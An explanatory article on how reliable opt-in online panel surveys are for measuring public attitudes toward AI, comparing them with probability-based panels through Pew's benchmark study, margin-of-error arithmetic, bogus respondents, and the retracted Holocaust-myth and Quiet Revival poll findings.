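# How reliable are opt-in panel surveys of public attitudes toward AI risk?

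## What a poll about AI measures and how its sample is found

Figures on what the public thinks about artificial intelligence come almost entirely from opinion surveys. A polling organisation questions a sample, often a thousand people or a few thousand, and uses their answers to estimate the views of the whole population. Pollsters now do much of this work online, drawing samples from two types of panel. A probability-based panel is a standing pool of people whom researchers selected at random, usually from a list of home addresses, and invited to join. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed themselves up to take online surveys, usually for small payments. Statisticians class samples from opt-in panels as nonprobability samples because nobody knows what chance any particular person had of being included. These samples are relatively cheap, and Mercer showed in *Online Panel Sample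 Quality* (2024) that by 2024 they had become the most common method among US election pollsters. Mercer works on survey methods at the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US institute that runs its own probability-based panel.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports that 66% want more regulation. Navigator is a US polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging. According to Navigator Research's *Our Methodology*, the "Americans" in its national surveys are usually about 1,000 registered voters. Navigator recruits them online through an opt-in panel vendor, checks them against a voter file (a database of registered voters) and balances the sample to match the electorate on demographic traits.

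For the 66% to describe the public, several things must be true. Registered voters must think about AI regulation roughly as unregistered adults do. People who take surveys for rewards must think about it roughly as people of the same age, sex and education who would never take one. The respondents must have read the question, answered it honestly, and understood "more regulation" as a reader of the headline does. Finally, chance in which thousand people were surveyed must not have moved the figure far.

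### How Pew recruits its panel

Pew's American Trends Panel supplied the respondents for a survey on Americans and AI in February 2026, and Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, set out the steps. Recruitment starts with the US Postal Service's file of delivery addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. About once a year Pew draws a random set of households from a list of this kind and posts each of them a letter with an advance reward. The adult with the next birthday gets the invitation, so the keenest member of the household cannot simply take the place. (Before 2018 Pew dialled random telephone numbers instead.)

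For each survey, Pew then draws a second random sample from the panel's members. In February 2026 it sampled 5,854 members, and 5,119 answered, 4,930 online and 189 by telephone with a live interviewer. Pew paid each respondent between $5 and $15, depending on how hard it is to reach people like them. Nobody can volunteer for the panel. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and bogus respondents, its methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, says that members have one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month on average, and earn about $11 per survey.

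Refusal is the weak point of Pew's panel. Of the members Pew sampled in February, 87% answered, but the cumulative response rate is 3% because most of the people whom recruiters originally selected never joined the panel or later dropped out. Pew therefore knows the chance that it would select a given address but not the chance that the person living there would agree to take part. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* includes this limit in its definition of a probability-based panel.

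NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits its AmeriSpeak panel on the same principle but follows the letters with telephone calls and visits from interviewers. The panel has 66,000 members aged 13 and over, according to NORC's *ESOMAR 37* (2024).

### How an opt-in sample comes together

That NORC document answers 37 standard questions that ESOMAR, a research industry body, wrote for people buying survey samples. Dynata, a large commercial supplier with nearly 70 million people on its books in 90 countries, has answered the same questions, and its *Panel quality as a core value* (2026) describes a very different operation. Dynata invites some recruits through airline, hotel or shop loyalty schemes, offering points for answering surveys; these people tend to be older and richer than average. It finds others through online advertisements, paid search results, billboards,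 mobile apps and social media influencers. Recruits from partner websites and social networks tend to be younger and are often more interested in technology, which is relevant to surveys about AI.

Software called a router then assigns panel members to surveys. When a member visits the panel's website or clicks on an invitation that doesn't name a particular survey, the router rules out surveys that have no room left for someone of that age or sex, shows some screening questions and offers one of the remaining surveys. A member who doesn't qualify gets more screening questions and perhaps another offer. So the people in a given opt-in survey are those who happened to log on while it was open and who belonged to a group the pollster still needed.

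A quota sample is an opt-in sample that the pollster fills until it matches the population on chosen traits. Dynata recommends setting quotas for at least age and gender. When Pew Research Center bought three opt-in samples of about 5,000 people each in 2021, all three suppliers set quotas for age by gender, for race and ethnicity, and for education. One supplier ran a marketplace that pools respondents from many sources, another used a single panel, and the third took about three-fifths of its sample from one panel and the rest from three marketplaces.

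Smaller firms work in much the same way. According to Talker Research's *Process + methodology*, the company adjusts its targeting during a survey until the quotas fill, turns away people who do not fit, and pays respondents in points worth a small amount of money. It does not weight the results afterwards. Jerit and Barabas (2023) consider "sampling" a misnomer because the firms choose people to fit a specification and the label covers more than one method.

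### Where the errors come in

Selection bias is error that arises when the people who end up in a sample differ from the population on the very thing the pollster wants to measure. If a survey can reach only people who would join a panel, a line of arithmetic gives the size of the error:

error = (share of the public who would never join) × (figure among joiners − figure among everyone else)

As a made-up example, suppose that 5% of adults would ever join a panel, that 66% of them want more AI regulation, and that 60% of all other adults do. The true figure for the public is then 60.3%, so a survey of joiners comes out 5.7 points too high. Interviewing 100,000 joiners instead of 1,000 would estimate the 66% more precisely but would not reduce this error.

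The effect of having too many frequent AI users in a sample depends on the question. In the October survey, 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI and 26% were more anxious than hopeful. Among people who seldom or never use it, 11% were more hopeful and 58% more anxious. An opt-in panel with too many frequent users would therefore make the public look much more hopeful than it is. It would barely change the share who want more regulation, because 62% of frequent users wanted that too. Random recruitment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. According to Mercer, probability-based panels contain too many people who are active in politics and civic life, and too few conservatives, Black and Hispanic adults, and people who are reluctant to go online.

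Bogus respondents cause a different kind of error. They answer without regard to the truth, whether to earn a payment quickly or because they are using a false identity. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a test in which 10% of an opt-in sample of 11,114 adults claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Many such people say yes to everything. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence, and on a question such as "Do you think AI is a threat to humanity?" it raises the share of yes answers regardless of what the public believes. The space station question exposes false answers because the researcher knows the right answer, but Mercer points out that for most questions there is no way to know whether a given answer is truthful.

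Pollsters try to correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches known population totals. On the American Trends Panel, each member starts with a weight that reflects their probability of recruitment. Opt-in respondents have no such probability, so in the 2021 comparison Pew gave each of them a starting weight of 1 and relied entirely on adjustment to population totals. Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster has asked about and has totals for, and poor weighting can spoil a good sample. Kennedy mentions recent election polls that used probability samples but were still far off because the pollsters had weighted them badly.

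Question wording can change a result even when the sample is perfect. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% view AI favourably and 45% unfavourably. It appeared the day before Navigator's headline on regulation and drew on the same survey of about a thousand people, yet Navigator used the word "divided" about AI and "overwhelmingly" about regulation. Earlier that month, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported results from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC. These figures are compatible, since a person can like a product, think its makers are going too fast and want rules for them.

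Answer options matter as much as the question. When Navigator asked people to pick their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose "safety and security", an option that covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. Someone worried about scam calls and someone worried about human extinction would both have chosen it, so readers can't tell from the 44% how many people fear extinction.

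### The margin of error

Chance remains, and it is the one source of error that pollsters can calculate. Suppose a researcher draws n people at random from a large population in which a share p holds some view. The share in the sample will differ from p by an amount that changes from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of draws fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth, which gives the usual formula:

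margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, where the margin is widest. For a sample of 1,000, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. Doubling the sample to 2,000 reduces it only to 2.2 points. Subgroups have much wider margins. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), published by the US pollsters' professional body, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives the example of 200 Hispanic respondents in a poll of 1,000, whose margin is 6.9 points. Weighting and other design features widen the margin further. For the 5,119 people in Pew's AI survey, the formula gives 1.4 points, but Pew reports 1.6, about what a simple random sample of 3,750 would have.

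This calculation depends on a random draw. An opt-in sample isn't drawn at random, so there are no other possible draws across which to compute a standard deviation. Putting 1,000 into the formula still gives 3 points, but that figure describes a hypothetical survey with a random sample. AAPOR therefore holds that the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in polls.

A pollster who wants a plus-or-minus figure anyway has to assume a statistical model that links the people who answered to the people who did not. The model usually assumes, in some form, that among people of the same age, sex, education and so on, whether someone joins a survey panel is unrelated to the opinion being measured. The pollster can then calculate a credibility interval, a range that contains the true figure with, say, 95% probability if the model is right. AAPOR warned in *Understanding a “credibility interval”*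 (2012) that there is no easy way to validate these models and that the interval can make a poll look more accurate than it is. Under the current rules in AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a pollster who publishes a precision figure for a nonprobability sample must explain how they specified the model, validated its assumptions and calculated the figure. Otherwise, the pollster must state that the sample is nonprobability and that no precision figure is available.

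Pew's 1.6-point margin of error also depends on an assumption: with a cumulative response rate of 3%, it is right only if weighting has corrected for the differences between people who took part and those who did not. AAPOR acknowledged in its 2012 statement that probability polls in general depend on this assumption. For the American Trends Panel, weighting has to account for who agreed to join and who stayed. For an opt-in panel, it also has to account for who saw the advertisement, who was interested in the rewards, who logged on that week and whom the survey router let through.

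### Why fear of AI is hard to check

The margin of error accounts only for chance, so researchers look for other errors by comparing survey estimates with benchmarks, which are trusted figures usually taken from official statistics or records. For example, official returns give Donald Trump 47% of the 2020 vote, so a survey that puts his share at 42% is 5 points too low. In its 2021 comparison, Pew used 28 benchmarks on voting, health, work, family and living conditions, and found that errors were on average about twice as large in the opt-in samples as in the probability-based panels.

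Those benchmarks all concern facts about people's lives or things they did. No official record shows how many people fear AI or how many want more regulation of it. Mercer noted in 2024 that the federal government cannot produce benchmarks even for party allegiance or religious affiliation. Pew has tried to fill that gap since 2020 with a large reference survey of random addresses, which people can answer on paper. Its response rate was 32% in 2024, far higher than most polls get, but it still relies on what people report about themselves.

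Answers about AI use are easier to check than opinions about AI. Yan (2025), in *What the Data Really Say About Americans' AI Use*, reports from AmeriSpeak data that 51% of Americans do not use AI for personal activities. Each respondent either had used AI this way or had not, so someone with the right account records could in principle find out how many had misremembered. No comparable record exists for opinions. Some people may have had no view on AI regulation until a pollster asked, in which case there was no earlier opinion for the survey to report accurately or inaccurately.

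Researchers can check these polls only indirectly. They can see whether a panel's answers match verifiable facts, put the same AI question to people recruited in a different way, or look for signs that respondents invented their answers. They must then infer what each result means for the answers about AI. If a panel overstates how many adults receive food stamps, it includes the wrong people or people giving false answers. Whether it also overstates fear of AI depends on whether those people answer that question differently from everyone else.

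## Six samples checked against official statistics

Pew Research Center ran its comparison with official benchmarks from June 14 to July 21, 2021, and published it in September 2023. Mercer and Lau gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults, about 5,000 from each of three probability-based panels and three opt-in suppliers. Earlier comparisons had never included more than one probability-based panel, so nobody could tell whether a good result came from random recruitment or from how well that particular panel was run.

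### How Pew set up the test

Pew weighted all six samples to the same population totals for age, sex, education, race and region, and for several traits that online samples tend to get wrong: volunteering, voter registration, party, religion and frequency of internet use. The company that ran the opt-in surveys removed 259 respondents who had rushed, given the same answer down a whole list, appeared twice or failed its other checks. The opt-in samples therefore benefited from quotas, cleaning and fairly elaborate weights, but Pew had designed those weights for its own panel and acknowledges that a different scheme or different benchmarks might have changed the results.

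The 28 benchmarks came mostly from large government surveys such as the American Community Survey, which people must answer by law. The rest came from vaccination counts and election returns. Official figures can also be wrong. In a 2022 lecture on the same data, *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith*, Kennedy showed an official figure of 33% for adults with a retirement account. The opt-in samples averaged 46% and the probability-based panels 51%, so the opt-in samples looked better. Pew then learned that the government survey behind the 33% severely undercounts such accounts, and switched to another government survey, which gives 49.9%. This reversed the ranking, with the probability-based panels off by 1.7 points on average and the opt-in samples by 4.2.

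Pew measured the error on each question as the average absolute gap between the survey and official figures for each possible answer. On smoking, for instance, official figures put daily smokers at 9.2% of adults, occasional smokers at 3.0%, former smokers at 22.2% and people who never smoked at 63.5%. The first opt-in sample missed these by 10.8, 3.9, 3.9 and 9.7 points, an average error of 7.1. The first probability-based panel missed them by 1.4, 0.0, 1.1 and 1.4, an average of 1.0. Pew then averaged these errors across all 28 questions.

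### How far off the samples were

The table gives the average size of the error on ten of the questions, in percentage points. The three opt-in samples had average errors of 6.4, 6.1 and 5.0 points, or 5.8 overall. The three probability-based panels had errors of 2.3, 3.0 and 2.5 points, or 2.6 overall, so each of them was more accurate than any of the opt-in samples.

| Question | Official figure | Probability-based panels | Opt-in samples |
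|---|---|---|---|
| Household received food stamps in 2020 | 11.1% | 6.1 | 16.1 |
| Received Social Security in 2020 | 21.8% | 4.6 | 15.2 |
| Worked at any time in 2020 | 64.2% | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Received unemployment compensation in 2020 | 9.3% | 4.9 | 9.6 |
| Received workers' compensation in 2020 | 0.4% | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| Ever diagnosed with high blood pressure | 31.1% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Has a food allergy | 9.4% | 3.3 | 6.1 |
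| Has health insurance | 90.8% | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Is a US citizen | 92.5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Voted in 2020 (eligible voters) | 66.2% | 8.2 | 1.3 |

About one in ten opt-in respondents said they had received workers' compensation, which is paid for injuries on the job. In the official data, one in 250 adults had received it.

Four of the largest errors are on questions about government benefits. Without those questions, the average error drops to 4.7 points for the opt-in samples and 2.3 for the probability-based panels, so the opt-in error is still about twice as large. Across all 28 questions, the opt-in samples did worse on 24, tied on how people voted in 2020, and did better on turnout, Covid vaccination and citizenship.

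Turnout was the only question that all three probability-based panels got badly wrong. Each overstated it by 8 or 9 points, even after Pew had weighted for volunteering and voter registration. They also overstated the share of fully vaccinated adults by 5 to 9 points. People who accept a posted invitation to join a survey panel are apparently also more likely than others to vote and get vaccinated. Answers about trust in institutions, or about whether government can regulate a new technology well, could easily be skewed in the same way.

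### Young and Hispanic respondents

Pew could check 25 of the questions within subgroups. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 for each group on the probability-based panels. For adults aged 65 and over, the opt-in error was only 2.6 points. In an example from the 2022 lecture, 29% of Hispanic opt-in respondents said they had served in the military, compared with an official figure of 4%.

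Pew also counted how many people claimed to have received at least three of four benefits in the same year (food stamps, Social Security, unemployment compensation and workers' compensation). In the official data, 0.1% of adults had, compared with 6% to 9% of all respondents in the opt-in samples and 15% to 18% of those under 30. Having too many veterans in a sample could explain the veterans figure, but it's hard to see how a panel could recruit so many people from such a tiny group by accident. On 16 yes/no questions that everyone answered, 8% of all adults in the opt-in samples, 15% of those under 30 and 19% of Hispanic adults said yes to ten or more, compared with 1% or 2% on the probability-based panels. Pew's explanation is that many of these people were bogus respondents who had also given a false age or ethnicity.

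False answers matter for weighting because a pollster who needs more young Hispanic men will count someone falsely claiming to be one several times over. Kennedy, Mercer and Lau (2024), in *Exploring the assumption that commercial online nonprobability survey respondents are answering in good faith*, conclude that statisticians have to deal with false answers as well as unrepresentative samples. False answers also affect a poll's breakdown by age. If an opt-in poll finds that adults under 30 are ten points less worried about AI than everyone else, that gap is smaller than the average error Pew found for that age group on factual questions.

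### Earlier comparisons

Earlier studies had found the same thing. In the 2022 lecture, Kennedy listed eleven comparisons, including Pew's own, that found opt-in surveys less accurate and two that found them just as accurate.

For *Comparing the Accuracy of RDD Telephone Surveys and Internet Surveys* (2011), Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues hired nine firms in 2004 and 2005 to put the same questions to about 1,000 adults each. One firm dialled random telephone numbers, one used an online panel recruited by random dialling, and seven used online volunteers. After weighting, the two random samples were off by 2.9 and 3.4 points on average, and the volunteer samples by 4.5 to 6.6. Weighting clearly improved only two of the seven volunteer samples and seems to have made one slightly worse. The telephone survey still overstated passport ownership by 9 points, about as much as several of the volunteer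 samples.

*The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* (MacInnis, Krosnick and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise with data from 2012, a longer list of benchmarks and six opt-in samples. It used root mean squared error, which squares each error before averaging, so large errors count for more. On questions that the firms had not used for quotas or weights, the random online panel had an error of 4.9 points after weighting, compared with 6.4 to 9.4 for the opt-in samples. Two samples that mixed random recruits with volunteers had errors of 6.0 and 6.3.

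MacInnis and colleagues also found that the samples' accuracy rankings on basic demographic traits and on the other questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10. In this test, a close match on age, sex and region, which pollsters often cite as evidence that a sample is sound, did little to predict accuracy on anything else. The firms and questions were not randomly selected, however, and the researchers advise treating their results as case studies.

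### Tests since Pew's

A later study, *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey* (Enns, Barry and colleagues, 2024), found that whether random or opt-in samples were more accurate depended on the question. It analysed a survey of 19,820 people, drawn from several samples of each type, in the weeks around the 2022 US midterm elections. Republicans won 51.4% of the two-party vote for the House of Representatives; the random samples gave 51.2% and the opt-in samples 48.8%, a gap small enough to be chance in samples of 1,000. The opt-in samples were somewhat closer to birth records on the number of children born since 2012. The random samples were better on home internet access, because most of the opt-in samples had too few people who pay for a connection. Peter Enns, the lead author, co-founded Verasight, a company that sells online survey samples.

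A Pennsylvania panel had a different weakness, which was that it overrepresented voters. Hopkins and Gorton (2024), in *On the Internet, No One Knows You're an Activist*, studied 11,000 people who took surveys without pay between 2020 and 2022, many of them recruited through advertisements on Facebook, Google and Instagram. They checked whether members had voted in official voter files instead of relying on self-reports. Of the members they could match, 87% had voted in the 2018 midterms, compared with 58% statewide, and 72% had voted in the 2020 primary, compared with 34% statewide. Advertisements aimed at less engaged people brought in few recruits.

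By contrast, Pew's paid opt-in samples had given almost exactly the right turnout figure. Pay probably explains part of the difference, since people who answer political surveys for free tend to care about politics. Different opt-in panels can therefore have opposite faults.

Probability-based panels also have errors. Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026), in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*, pooled 44 studies from 12 countries and found an average relative bias of 23%. Relative bias is the error as a percentage of the true figure, so 23% means 2.3 points when the truth is 10% and 11.5 points when it is 50%. This makes errors on rare things look very large. On food stamps, Pew's probability-based panels had a relative bias of 55% and the opt-in samples 145%. In the pooled studies, relative bias was about 19 percentage points higher on highly sensitive questions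 than on questions with no sensitivity. The analysis did not cover opt-in panels, so it doesn't overturn Pew's ranking, but it does show that estimates from probability-based panels can't be treated as the true figures.

### The case for opt-in panels

Defenders of opt-in panels can point to the low response rates of probability-based surveys. The three probability-based panels in Pew's test had cumulative response rates of 1.4%, 3% and 7%. In the 2022 midterm survey, 4.3% of adults who received a posted invitation took part, as did 1.3% of those in the English-language telephone sample. When nearly everyone declines, the respondents have in a sense chosen themselves, and the pollster has to weight the sample to resemble the country, just as an opt-in pollster does.

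Much of this argument is right, and the errors on turnout and vaccination fit it. Random selection can also fail badly. In the midterm survey, two random samples of registered voters, with response rates of 6% by post and 0.8% by text message, put the Republican share at about 45%, more than 6 points too low. But if opt-in and random panels depended equally on weighting, the same weights should have left similar errors in both, and in Pew's test they left twice as much error in the opt-in samples. Response rate also didn't predict accuracy among the random panels, where the one with a rate of 1.4% had the smallest error. MacInnis and colleagues found that their telephone firm's response rate dropped from 36% in 2004 to 15% in 2012, while its average error rose by one point, a change that could easily be chance. A low response rate does harm only if the people who refuse differ on the thing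 being measured, and people who throw away the letter unopened may not.

The results for older adults are more favorable to opt-in panels. Among people aged 65 or over, the opt-in samples were nearly as accurate as the probability-based panels, and hardly any opt-in respondents said yes to ten or more of the 16 questions. Random recruitment may therefore help mainly by excluding dishonest respondents, and less by providing a better cross-section of the public. An opt-in vendor that could keep dishonest respondents out by other means might close much of the gap in accuracy.

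Some vendors say their opt-in samples are more accurate than others. Kennedy, Mercer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys*, compared nine opt-in samples from eight vendors and concluded that the choice of vendor matters, with one sample clearly ahead. The polling company YouGov cites that study in its article *Pew Research* as evidence that it outperforms its competitors. Verasight repeated most of Pew's later test on its own panel in 2023. In *We Replicated Pew Research Center's Recent Benchmarking Study*, Enns, Goranson and colleagues (2023) report a smaller error than any of Pew's three opt-in samples and results within about 1.5 points of the probability-based panels on average. Verasight recruits some members by random post and text message, verifies phone numbers and pays people even if a survey screens them out, which removes one motive for lying.

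These companies are evaluating their own products. Verasight asked 25 of the 28 questions, and two of the three it dropped, about work during the pandemic, were among those on which the opt-in samples had done badly. Dropping them was reasonable because the answers would have changed by 2023, but it makes the comparison less even. NORC's *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble* states that no independent evidence shows vendors' own methods consistently reducing fraud or improving accuracy, though NORC sells a competing product. The independent evidence comes from MacInnis and colleagues, who found that one opt-in sample was consistently the worst and none was consistently the best. A good vendor may therefore exist, but a poll buyer needs a recent outside test to identify one.

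Opt-in surveys have their best record on elections. Enns and colleagues cite an analysis of 355 surveys from the last two months of the 2020 presidential campaign, in which surveys that mixed opt-in and random samples were the most accurate, followed by opt-in surveys and then by purely random ones. *Re-Examining the Validity of Different Survey Modes for Measuring Public Opinion* (Ansolabehere and Schaffner, 2011) compared a carefully run opt-in panel with telephone and postal surveys in 2010, and is one of the two studies on Kennedy's list that are favourable to opt-in surveys. In Pew's test, opt-in and random samples both had an average error of 1.2 points on the 2020 vote.

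Vote estimates are unusually easy to adjust, however, because party allegiance predicts votes very well, pollsters can weight on party, and official results regularly show whether the adjustments worked. Still, the Pennsylvania panel had far too many committed voters even though it was roughly balanced between Democrats and Republicans. No trait predicts opinion on AI as strongly as party predicts votes, or at least none that pollsters have agreed on, and there is no official result to check AI figures against. A good election forecast is evidence that a firm's respondents are real and that it can weight by party, but it is much weaker evidence that the firm's AI figures are accurate.

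Opt-in surveys can cost much less. According to Verasight, in 2023 NORC charged at least $3,000 for three questions on a shared survey, while Verasight charged academics and nonprofits about $5,000 for fifty, or roughly $1,000 a question compared with $100. The savings can buy a larger sample, which only reduces chance error, or more questions, which are worth more. To learn how wording changes answers, a researcher can show two versions of an AI question to random halves of an opt-in sample. Hopkins and Gorton cite several studies in which experiments on such samples gave results that held up elsewhere, so the cheaper sample may be the sensible choice for that purpose. A headline such as "two-thirds of Americans want X" needs the percentage itself to be right, which is what Pew's test measured.

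### From food stamps to opinions about AI

All 28 of Pew's benchmarks concern facts or behaviour, so applying the result to attitudes toward AI requires an argument. The main premise is that the same people answer both kinds of question, often minutes apart. Someone who falsely reports receiving workers' compensation is unlikely to start answering carefully when the next question is about AI, and if the sample is unrepresentative, its makeup is the same for every question.

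For false answers, the size of the carry-over can be estimated. Suppose a share b of respondents says yes to everything, the rest answer honestly, and the true share of yes answers is p. Then:

survey result = b + (1 − b) × p

error = b × (1 − p)

With b at 8%, roughly the share of heavy yes-sayers in Pew's opt-in samples, the formula gives an error of 8.0 points on workers' compensation, where the true figure is 0.4%. The actual error was 9.4 points. If 60% of the public truly thought AI should face more regulation, the same yes-sayers would raise the survey result to 63%. If 5% truly thought AI would wipe out humanity within ten years, the survey would report nearly 13%. False yes answers barely change a large majority but can more than double a small minority, so Pew's 5.8 points can't serve as a margin of error for every AI figure.

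The formula does not cover questions without a "yes" option, such as whether AI development is moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. It doesn't cover selection bias either. Yes-saying cannot be the whole problem, because the opt-in samples understated the share of adults with a job by about 12 points. If people without jobs think differently about AI from workers of the same age and education, an opt-in AI poll will be off by an unknown amount in an unknown direction. Panel members may also care more than other people about whatever the survey covers. *National Surveys via RDD Telephone Interviewing versus the Internet* (Chang and Krosnick, 2009) found that volunteers in a survey about politics were unusually engaged in politics and knew a lot about it.

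A sceptic can object that the worst errors have a cause that matters less for opinion questions about AI. Pew suggests that some respondents say yes to questions about benefits or vaping because they think a no will end the survey and cost them the payment. An opinion question about AI doesn't look like a test of eligibility, so these respondents would have less reason to lie.

Opinion questions have had the same problem, though. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) reports on more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. Between 4% and 7% of respondents in the opt-in sources were bogus. They tended to choose positive answers, which could shift approval ratings by several points, even though approving of a politician doesn't qualify anyone for a survey. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* reports two replications of a published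 study of political beliefs. The original result appeared again on the same survey platform but not on a larger, better panel. The paper attributes the original finding to inattentive and fraudulent respondents whom attention checks (questions with a known right answer) had not fully screened out.

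## Two headline findings undone by false respondents

In December 2023, The Economist's *One in five young Americans thinks the Holocaust is a myth* reported a finding that bogus respondents had apparently produced. In a poll that YouGov ran for the magazine on its opt-in panel, 20% of US adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". According to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), the result made international news and inflamed social media arguments about the war between Israel and Hamas, then two months old. The Economist noted that the share was similar at every level of education and suggested that social media might play a role.

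### Pew's repeat of the Holocaust question

From January 16 to 21, 2024, Pew asked 5,140 members of its American Trends Panel five of the poll's questions, using the same wording and format. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 3% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, the same share as in every other age group.

Pew's panel members were probably not hiding an ugly opinion. Both surveys were online, so respondents had little reason to be embarrassed in front of an interviewer, and the results also differed on abortion, where opposition is an ordinary opinion. In the YouGov poll, 48% of under-30s said abortion should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's repeat. Three other random-sample surveys in 2023, which worded the abortion question somewhat differently, found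 26% to 28% of young adults opposed.

Pew already had a reason to distrust young respondents in opt-in samples. In February 2022 it had asked an opt-in sample whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share rounds to zero in every group, but 12% of those who gave an age under 30 said yes. So did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of non-Hispanic respondents.

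Pew also criticised the wording. Agree-or-disagree statements encourage people to agree whatever the content, some respondents may not be sure what "a myth" means, and others may take offence and answer to make a point. The wording doesn't explain the gap, since Pew used the same words and got 3%, but it did make it easy for people who weren't reading to give a shocking answer.

Some of the generational difference was real. Young adults on Pew's panel were less likely than older ones to say that Israel has a right to exist, as other random-sample polls have found. A poll with many false answers can therefore get the direction of a difference right while greatly misstating its size.

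The Economist added an editor's note about Pew's findings to its article on March 27, 2024, almost four months after publishing it. In *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, the political scientist John Sides (2024) argues that many readers drew too broad a conclusion. He points to opt-in polls' good record on elections and advises caution about any single finding, especially one that depends on a small subgroup and a controversial subject. That advice seems right but incomplete, because YouGov's next failure involved a sample of 13,000 people and an uncontroversial question about going to church.

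### The churchgoing survey

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, which compared two YouGov surveys of England and Wales. The surveys covered 19,101 adults in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024 (Church Times, *Bible Society says its Quiet Revival report was based on a 'faulty' survey*, 2026). Between them, the share who went to church at least once a month rose from 8% to 12%, and among 18- to 34-year-olds it more than tripled. The usual formula gives a margin of error below one point for a sample of 13,146, so the rise was too large to put down to chance.

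The British Social Attitudes survey found a decline instead. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) runs it every year, choosing people at random from the postal address file. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (2026) analysed the survey's data and found that churchgoing Christians, those attending at least monthly, fell from 12% of adults in 2018 to 9% in 2024, and from 8% to 6% among 18- to 34-year-olds. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) added the 2025 survey of 4,468 people, in which 5% of adults attended a Christian service every week, compared with 8% in 2018. Among under-35s the weekly figure was 4%.

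The British Social Attitudes survey isn't a perfect check. It moved from home interviews to online questionnaires in 2020, and part of the decline it found could come from that change, because people may admit more readily online than in person that they skip church. It also covers Scotland and words its questions differently, which may be why it started at 12% and YouGov at 8%. But other evidence suggests a decline too. In the official Labour Force Survey, which interviews over 50,000 people in a typical quarter, the share of British adults who call themselves Christian fell from 54% in early 2018 to 44% in summer 2025. Large denominations' own counts show attendance still below its pre-pandemic level.

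NatCen also suggests why churchgoers might have believed the report based on what they saw around them. Weekly attendance among people aged 70 and over fell from 18% to 9% between 2017 and 2025, and a congregation that loses its oldest members looks younger even if no young people join.

For nearly a year the rebuttals made little difference. The political scientist John Curtice published NatCen's contrary figures in December 2025, but Pew found no media coverage of them in the next three weeks, while news outlets kept citing *The Quiet Revival*. YouGov had repeatedly told the Bible Society, in answer to its questions, that the data were sound. YouGov's research team had rechecked the data when the report first attracted attention and found nothing wrong.

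After further criticism, YouGov analysed the data again with newer tools. On March 26, 2026, it published *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, which attributes the error to fraudulent respondents and says there were enough of them to make "a few points difference to the key result". The Bible Society withdrew the report the same day. YouGov's chief executive apologised and took full responsibility.

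YouGov normally screens out people who are outside the UK, try to take a survey more than once, or answer inattentively or at random. According to the Bible Society, YouGov staff failed to switch on significant parts of this screening for the 2024 survey. Mbakwe, in *'Frustrating and disappointing'*, adds that the screening should also have caught people who finished too quickly. YouGov says only that some measures "were not administered in the optimal way". Nobody has raised concerns about the 2018 survey.

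The survey's quotas made the damage worse by drawing in people who impersonated young minority adults. YouGov had set quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity because it wanted a representative sample of young people from each ethnic group. Few genuine young minority adults belong to the panel, and YouGov says fraudsters impersonate them because they expect more survey invitations and rewards.

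Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026) reports that the Bible Society still stands by its general account of a Christian resurgence, citing Bible sales, adult baptisms and other surveys. YouGov promised to repeat the survey with about 13,000 people, with fieldwork by early summer 2026. The Bible Society's chief executive, Paul Williams, said in Psephizo's *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?* that the society was also looking for firms that could run random-sample surveys, and that the new report would probably come in October. No results from the repeat survey seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

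### Who gives false answers, and why

Bogus respondents are motivated mainly by money. Each survey pays little, so they earn more by finishing many of them quickly. Reading the questions slows them down, and so does being turned away for not fitting the sample. Mercer argues that this gives people, or organisations, an incentive to claim whatever identity gets them through. Young and Hispanic adults are in demand among American researchers. Another, simpler explanation for the surplus of supposed Hispanics is that many questionnaires ask "Are you Hispanic?" as a yes/no question, and bogus respondents tend to say yes.

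In *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*, the survey firm SSRS distinguishes between programs that complete surveys automatically, professional survey-takers who click at random, and ordinary people who are distracted that day. Pollsters often can't tell from the data which of these gave a false answer, and it makes little difference for estimating public opinion.

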